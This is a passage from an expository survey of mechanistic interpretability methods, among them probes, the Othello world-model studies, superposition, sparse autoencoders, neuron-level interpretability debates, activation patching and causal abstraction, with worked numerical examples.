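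Removing a property can also remove related information. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the model back the correct labels and retraining its last step. That restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech but not for grammatical relations. And since they intervened just before the model's output, a property that made no difference there might have been used in an earlier layer.

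### The board inside a game-playing network

A network trained on the board game Othello has become the standard example of following a probe with an intervention. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips them to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games made of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "C4", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves did almost as well, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

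Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, but on the random network they did hardly better than linear ones. The trained network therefore appeared to keep track of the board, but in a complicated form.

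To see whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read a different board, for example one with a white disc turned black:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and the new board, and α is the size of the step. They made this change in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise draw on unaltered information. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59), which can't have appeared in the training data.

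Contrary to the earlier finding, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board has a linear form when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A linear probe using these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. Colour had been hard to read because a disc is black either if it is "mine" and Black is to move or if it is "yours" and White is to move, and no weighted sum of ownership and whose turn it is gives the right answer. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per position.

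Garg's floor supports the revision. A simple model based on who placed each disc, ignoring flips, correctly classifies 80% of squares as black, white or empty, while the original linear probe gets only 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, so the network must be keeping track of flips. The information the first probes found was real, but it should have been described as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

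The network seems to combine its representation of the board with shortcuts. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, but editing the board representation still changed the predictions in those positions.

Whether a network learns a consistent board also depends on its training. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on championship games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the probes had error rates of at least 9.4%. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that this network usually failed to predict the same next moves when different openings led to the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, conclude that probes can find a nearly perfect board in a network that has mostly memorised statistics of its training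 games. That overstates the case, since neither the probes nor the moves were nearly perfect for this network. But a partly readable board doesn't guarantee that the network will make the same predictions whenever the board is the same.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Editing the board under one version worked almost as well with directions from another version's probe as with directions from its own, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. Cao and colleagues have since trained probes that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and different kinds of illegal move from each other. They leave for future work whether the network uses these distinctions, so the evidence about the rules, like the evidence about the board before anyone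 edited it, shows only that the information can be read from the network's activity.

### Naming a unit by what excites it

Researchers use a probe to look for a chosen property in a network. They can also start with a unit and try to work out what it responds to. In feature visualisation, a researcher repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a noisy image to increase one unit's activation, usually with some constraint to keep the image from turning into static. If the result is full of curved, fur-like textures, the researcher might call the unit a fur detector. A simpler option is to search a large dataset for the examples that activate the unit most.

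Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the researcher's impression with a measurement. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, it marks the places where the activation is in its top 0.5%, and compares them with the outlines for each concept:

overlap = area in both / area in either

The unit is named after the concept with the greatest overlap, provided the overlap is above 4%. This threshold is low, so a unit called a "lamp" detector may respond to many things that aren't lamps.

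In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the naming of neurons in language models. They showed GPT-4 pieces of text and a neuron's activation on each word, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the roughly 300,000 neurons they described in GPT-2 XL, an older model, only about 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a good score shows only that a description predicts when a unit is active, and doesn't show what the activity causes.

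Names based on extreme examples can also misdescribe when a unit is active. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset had a different theme that looked just as convincing. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so its top examples may all come from one small cluster.

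Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a similar problem with feature visualisation in 2023. They built networks that behaved normally on photographs but whose units produced arbitrary pictures when visualised. One design contained a part that distinguished photographs from artificially optimised images and switched the unit's response accordingly. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce that exact mechanism, but they also found that ordinary networks process the optimised images very differently from natural ones, so the pictures may be poor evidence of what a unit does with a photograph.

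The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that methods of this kind don't support claims about a unit's functional role. He accepts that networks may learn human concepts, but thinks the evidence is against the idea that they store each concept in a single unit. A unit that responds strongly to dogs may have little to do with how the network recognises dogs, because its function depends on what later layers do with its output. This view fits a 2018 finding by Ari Morcos and colleagues that, in image classifiers, a unit's preference for one class of image was a poor guide to how much removing the unit hurt the network's performance.

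Freiesleben's argument applies to inferring a role from the examples alone. A description could still be a good hypothesis about the role, which an intervention could confirm. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Othello network in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a short set of yes-or-no rules to each neuron, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine". In one layer, such rules explained at least 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

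Singh and colleagues then set the neurons for one pattern to zero and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. As a control, they looked at positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the control group. The descriptions therefore provide some information about what the neurons do. But the move usually kept much more than 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also have been supporting it.

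## Into what parts can a trained network be divided?

Finding whatever else supported those Othello moves requires deciding what counts as a part of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as dividing a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A poor division makes the later steps harder, because a part that does several unrelated jobs has no short, accurate description.

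Neurons and attention heads are built into a network's design. Researchers also study directions in activation space, features in a learned dictionary of directions, and pieces of the weights.

### Neurons, heads and directions

Neurons are good candidates for real parts of a network. The network applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with mixtures of them would generally change what the network computes. By contrast, an engineer could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get almost exactly the same model. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so researchers look for meaningful directions in it instead, such as the "mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello network.

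Neurons are a problematic unit because many seem to have several unrelated functions. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too, so studying heads instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem.

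Directions allow more freedom, but a space has infinitely many of them. A probe finds a direction for a concept the researcher already has in mind, so it doesn't help find concepts nobody thought to look for. To list the network's own features, researchers need a theory of how the network arranges them.

### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known theory is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if few features are active at once. For example, a passage of text might contain Hebrew, DNA sequences or legal jargon, but rarely all three.

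They tested the idea in small networks that compress a list of feature values, s, into fewer numbers, h, and then try to recover the list:

h = Ws

ŝ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant from b, and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. The directions can point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying any direction by itself gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −0.5. With b set to zero, the results are:

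| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, it recovers them at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out entirely.

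Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p²(1 + p). The alternative, giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average value, p, for the third, has an error of p(1 − p). The triangle has a lower error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.1, its error is 0.0165, compared with 0.09 for the alternative.

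The example also shows how superposition would make neurons hard to interpret. If each dimension is a neuron, the second neuron's value is 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third, while the first neuron responds to all three. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, although the features are distinct.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. In their toy models, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and the change from not sharing dimensions to sharing them was abrupt. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

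Large networks have more room for superposition because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that if one linear map has to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. For some families of logical tasks, computing the answers also takes a wider network than storing them, so a layer may be able to hold more features than a network of that width could compute.

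*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. For example, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A method that looks only for single directions could break the circle into several features and miss how they fit together.

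### Learning a dictionary of features

If superposition is common, researchers need to recover the overlapping directions from activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first line, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction, a column of D, by that feature's activation and adds up the results. E and D are matrices of weights, and c and d are constants. The first term of the loss measures how badly the sum ĥ matches the original h. The second penalises the total activity, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D have a fixed length, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making z tiny and D enormous.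 Many later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. They extracted a dictionary of 4,096 features from its 512 neurons. Some of these features, including ones for Hebrew text and DNA sequences, were not apparent in any single neuron.

The loss measures how compactly the features describe the activations, not whether later layers use them. A feature can therefore reflect a regularity in the training text that the model passes along without using. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can look interpretable too.

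A transcoder comes closer to describing a computation. It has the same structure, but takes the input x to a block of neurons and learns to predict the block's output:

loss = ‖block(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Here ŷ is the weighted sum of the transcoder's directions. A transcoder can replace the block that transforms the activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. Researchers can therefore multiply a feature's output direction by the input weights of a feature in a later block to calculate how strongly the first directly drives the second. But a transcoder learns its own way of computing the output from x. Even if it matched the block's output perfectly, it might not work the way the block does, just as two networks can compute a minimum by different steps.

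### What happens when the dictionary changes size

The researcher chooses how many features a dictionary has, and the choice affects which features appear. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. This feature splitting might be harmless, since both dictionaries could be correct at different levels of detail, like maps of different scales. But it makes it hard to call any feature a basic part of the network, because a larger dictionary might divide it again.

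Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is worse because it leaves unmarked exceptions in a feature. A dictionary might have a feature that is active on words that start with S, except for a few words such as "short", for which a more specific feature is active instead. This happens because the sparsity penalty favors lower total activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. Describing it with both features gives a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them describes the same activation with an activity of √2, about 1.41, so the loss is lower if "short" has its own feature and the general one is inactive. Someone who relied on the general feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the first letter of "short".

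In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model by inserting features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one. They also trained a small dictionary on the directions in a large one and found that many of the large dictionary's features could be divided further. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

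Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take these results to mean that a dictionary doesn't recover the network's true features. They say that without a standard set of features, the division is "arbitrary up to rotation" and attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. The first conclusion goes too far. Rotating the directions would generally change the sparsity penalty, so training favours some directions over others, and most of the larger dictionary's features weren't new. An intervention on a feature can also be meaningful even if the feature has parts, just as a biologist can learn something by removing a heart even though it is made of cells. But Leask's results do undermine any claim that a dictionary has listed all of a network's features or found its smallest ones.

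Dictionaries also leave out part of the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with a sparse autoencoder's version usually made a language model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Papers often report this damage as a small rise in prediction error, which makes it look minor, because the last small improvements take the most computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but noted that converting to computing power accurately is hard. The estimate is for 2024 dictionaries, and errors may accumulate in a circuit that uses dictionaries in several layers. As for whether the features are useful in practice, Potts mentions in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders do worse than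 even simple baselines on a test called AxBench.

### Dividing up the effects

One response to these problems is to look for patterns in how neurons affect the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier. They used integrated gradients to score how much each channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image, contributed to the network's top answer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these scores instead of on the activations. Each feature it learned is a group of channels that tend to act on the output together.

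Activation and contribution scores can differ greatly. A very active channel can push the output down, but only its contribution shows this, because ReLU activations are never negative. In the middle layers, groups found from contributions matched image classes more closely than those found from activations. Removing the 2% of channels most associated with the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on pictures of those spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

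Melander and colleagues call a contribution a "direct causal measure". The removals are direct evidence, but the contributions are computed with integrated gradients, so they depend on the choice of baseline and of which output to explain. A channel that matters only when another one fails might have a low contribution.

### Dividing up the weights

Activations show what a network does on particular inputs, while the weights contain everything it learned. Dan Braun and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the weights in 2025. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes a network's complete set of weights θ as a sum:

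θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The pieces must add up to the original weights. As few pieces as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each piece should also be as simple as possible, meaning that it reads from and writes to few directions. A piece can include weights from several layers, so it could in principle capture a whole mechanism spread over many neurons.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). One way to divide it is:

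(3, 1), (1, 3) = (2, 2), (2, 2) + (1, −1), (−1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), the first piece produces the whole output, (4, 4), and the second produces nothing. For the input (1, −1), the first produces nothing and the second produces (2, −2). Each input uses only one piece, so this division works well if the layer receives no other inputs. But if the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), both pieces are needed every time. It would then be better to split the matrix by columns, into one piece with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3), because each input would use only one of them. The weights are the same in both cases, so the best division depends on the data as well as the network.

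Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced a version that scales better. It divides each weight matrix into pieces that each read a single direction and write a single direction, and learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, it shrinks the pieces it predicts are unimportant by random amounts and checks that the network's output stays the same. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once, because the errors from two removed pieces might cancel out.

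Parameter decomposition avoids the transcoder's problem of substituting a different computation, because its pieces must add up to the network's real weights. But it still needs a measure of simplicity and a set of inputs, and both 2025 papers tested it mainly on small networks built for those tests.

### Were neurons legible all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, that much of this effort was unnecessary. He had helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons, and now works at the AI company Goodfire. He argues that he and others misread those examples, and that most neurons have functions people can understand without a dictionary.

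Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay, Gao Yunyi (2026) explains that foxes' faces and jets of flame also activate the neuron, while round objects suppress it. The foxes and flames make the description more convincing, because if it covered only cats and cars, it would be little more than a new label for an odd mixture.

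The other famous example was a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, later neurons should recover the car information from that combination, but Cammarata now says that none do. Gao reports that his team traced and removed connections and concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be dogs or cars. Images optimised to excite the neurons looked like dogs because the training photographs included many more dogs than cars.

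Cammarata calls the more general pattern "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one function and gradually takes on related ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it detect only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think it had two unrelated functions.

His figures are much higher than earlier ones:

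| Network | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1, original design, last layer | Almost none easily interpretable |
| InceptionV1, improved design, last layer | 99–100% easily interpretable |
| Qwen3-32B, a language model | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The improved InceptionV1 has the same size and training data as the original, which suggests that the original's last layer was untidy because of its design rather than a shortage of neurons. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. So the result shows only that some networks can have legible neurons.

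The figures for Qwen3-32B come from a preliminary audit that counts "poles". A neuron in this kind of model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole with its own job. He acknowledges that the share with one job depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. One neuron, for example, activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic* but also activates weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations in the smaller samples he examined more closely, he puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures at around 97%.

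Gao also describes a stress test in which Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each responded to a broader but still recognisable category, and one combined ten previously separate detectors for curves at different angles.

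This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. The theory predicts that features share dimensions when they rarely occur together, but curves and circles are common in photographs and often appear in the same one. Elhage and colleagues also found that their toy models sometimes merged correlated features when there were too few dimensions, so broad curve detectors are consistent with the theory too. A better test would narrow a layer whose features are rare and unrelated.

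Gao also reports Cammarata's finding that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. If this holds in language models, it would remove much of the reason for using dictionaries, which are supposed to produce narrower and clearer parts.

### How researchers responded

Several researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, quotes objections gathered by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks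 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his complaint that it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's. Researchers might find a reasonable label for 90% of neurons without explaining how the neurons work together to write a paragraph, just as a list of every employee's job title doesn't explain how a company makes cars. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

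In a technical paper that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

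They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description can rule out most random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

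The result comes from one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether it holds for others. The researchers behind this post took 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

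| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. For someone trying to explain a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because nobody can follow a list of 286,000 parts, however clear each one is. A shorter list may be enough for a particular question, since these neurons support everything the model does with the token. According to the post, earlier work by the research group Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

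inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 92.2% depends on what it leaves out. Tigges and colleagues hadn't touched one expert that processes every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. The post doesn't test the 90% figure for neurons with one main job, which its writers plan to check in a separate study.

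Part of the disagreement is about when two of a neuron's jobs count as the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they contribute as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and on one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

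Describing a neuron by its output gives it a consistent role even when its inputs have little in common, which fits the view that a part's function is what it contributes to the whole. But this explains only what happens after the neuron activates. Anyone tracing how the model got from the Gospel to "John" would still have to find out what activated the neuron.

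## Does changing a part and watching the output establish a mechanism?

A researcher can change part of the network and run it again to find out what activated the "John" neuron, or whether the model needed it. Such experiments provide the causal evidence that probes and feature descriptions lack. But the result can have several explanations, whether or not the output changes.

### Removing a part

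The simplest experiment is ablation. A researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with one part's activation overwritten, and compares the outputs. The new value can be zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on an unrelated input.

The choice of replacement value affects the result. Suppose a part's activation always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to 10 removes only the small variation that carries information, while setting it to zero also removes a large constant that later layers depend on.

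Ablation is also imprecise when many units share the same information. Millière and Buckner recall that early researchers removed units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it can in a damaged brain. Removing one unit from such a network may slightly impair many abilities without showing what the unit contributes to any of them.

### Swapping in an activation from another input

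Activation patching is more specific, because it compares two inputs that differ in only one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the saved one.

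If the model answers "Rome" in the second run and "Paris" in the third, the part matters for the answer. To measure smaller effects, researchers often use logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They subtract the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" in each run and calculate:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching restores half the effect. The score depends on the unit of measurement. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 98%, 12% and 73% in the three runs, and the same patch would restore 71% of the lost probability.

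### Which route does the effect take?

A part can affect the output directly or by changing other parts. Causal mediation analysis separates these effects. Suppose z = 2, a second part computes m = 3z, and the output is y = z + m, which is 8. A researcher can test what z contributes in three ways:

| Effect | Values set | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | z = 0, and m responds | 0 | −8 |
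| Direct | z = 0, with m held at 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Indirect | z = 2, with m set to the 0 it would have had | 2 | −6 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because this network only adds and multiplies by constants. They may not add up in networks with nonlinear functions.

Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection. The researcher changes what one part passes to another, while everything else still receives the first part's original activation. This could show, for example, that one attention head affects the answer by changing where a later head attends. Path patching shows more of a mechanism than patching a whole head does, but not what information travels along the connection.

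### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a claim about what a network's parts compute. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the proposed algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Running the base with the source's S should therefore change the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

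The researcher then makes the matching change in the network. They run it on the base, but replace the activation of the part that supposedly holds S with that part's activation on the source, and check whether the network outputs 12. This is called an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result predicted in advance.

One correct prediction is weak evidence, especially with these two inputs. If the network first computed b + c instead, swapping that sum would also give 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Using (4, 5, 10) as the source would distinguish the two computations, because swapping a + b still gives 12 but swapping b + c gives 16.

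Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the general definition. Let τ be a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under τ if, for every input and every change to the network,

τ(network after the change) = algorithm after the translated change

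Real networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. A perfect score on a sample of swaps is weaker evidence of this match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats many other methods, including path patching and mediation analysis, as applications of the same framework.

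### Searching for the right direction

A network may store a variable along a direction that combines several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden units, adds those values, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8.

For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true". If the first unit held the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) case into the (0, 1) case would change the answer to "true". But the hidden units then sum to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low to change the answer. Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates, and copying the first coordinate instead does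 change the answer to "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Gradient descent adjusts v so that the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some dimensions set aside for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

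Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether (w = x) = (y = z), which holds when "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. They found directions for "w = x" and "y = z" with 100% accuracy. They also reached 100% accuracy for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", in a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another.

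The two perfect scores had different explanations. The language model's supposed entailment variable turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words, while the equality network's representation of "w = x" could not be split into representations of w and x.

This can happen in the adder. Suppose it holds copies of a, b and c and adds all three in its last step. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the copies from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), so the output becomes 12. The same swap gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so the alignment for S would be perfect even though the network never computes S as a separate step.

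### When either of two parts is enough

Interventions can also make an important part look irrelevant. If the output is max(h₁, h₂) and both units equal 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each unit is enough to produce the output by itself.

The result also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose both units are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

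| Output | Put the clean h₁ into the corrupted run | Put the corrupted h₁ into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| max(h₁, h₂) | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |
| min(h₁, h₂) | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first kind of patch tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. A researcher who used only one kind of patch would miss h₁ in one of these two networks.

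*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that overdetermination is the main weakness of causal methods and recommends richer, more targeted interventions. Removing parts in combination would reveal the two units in the max network. But a network with 100 parts has more than 10³⁰ combinations, so researchers need some idea of which ones to try.

### Networks that compensate for damage

In the max network, both units are already active before any ablation. In a language model, other parts can also change what they do when one part is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 prompts about facts and a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of the language model Chinchilla. They replaced one layer's output with its outputs on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's original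 answer.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. It also made late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lower it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 10 to the answer's logit might therefore appear to add only 3 when a researcher removes it.

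Researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 and suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model showed the behaviour despite being trained without dropout. They don't know the cause. They also worked with whole layers, so they couldn't say which heads took over or whether the same ones took over each time.

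The result undermines the common inference that a part contributes little if removing it has little effect. The part may still have been producing the answer in the normal run. Measuring its direct effect on the output would reveal this, but would miss anything it contributes through later parts.

Some models make similar adjustments even without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if two contributions were equally large, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first.

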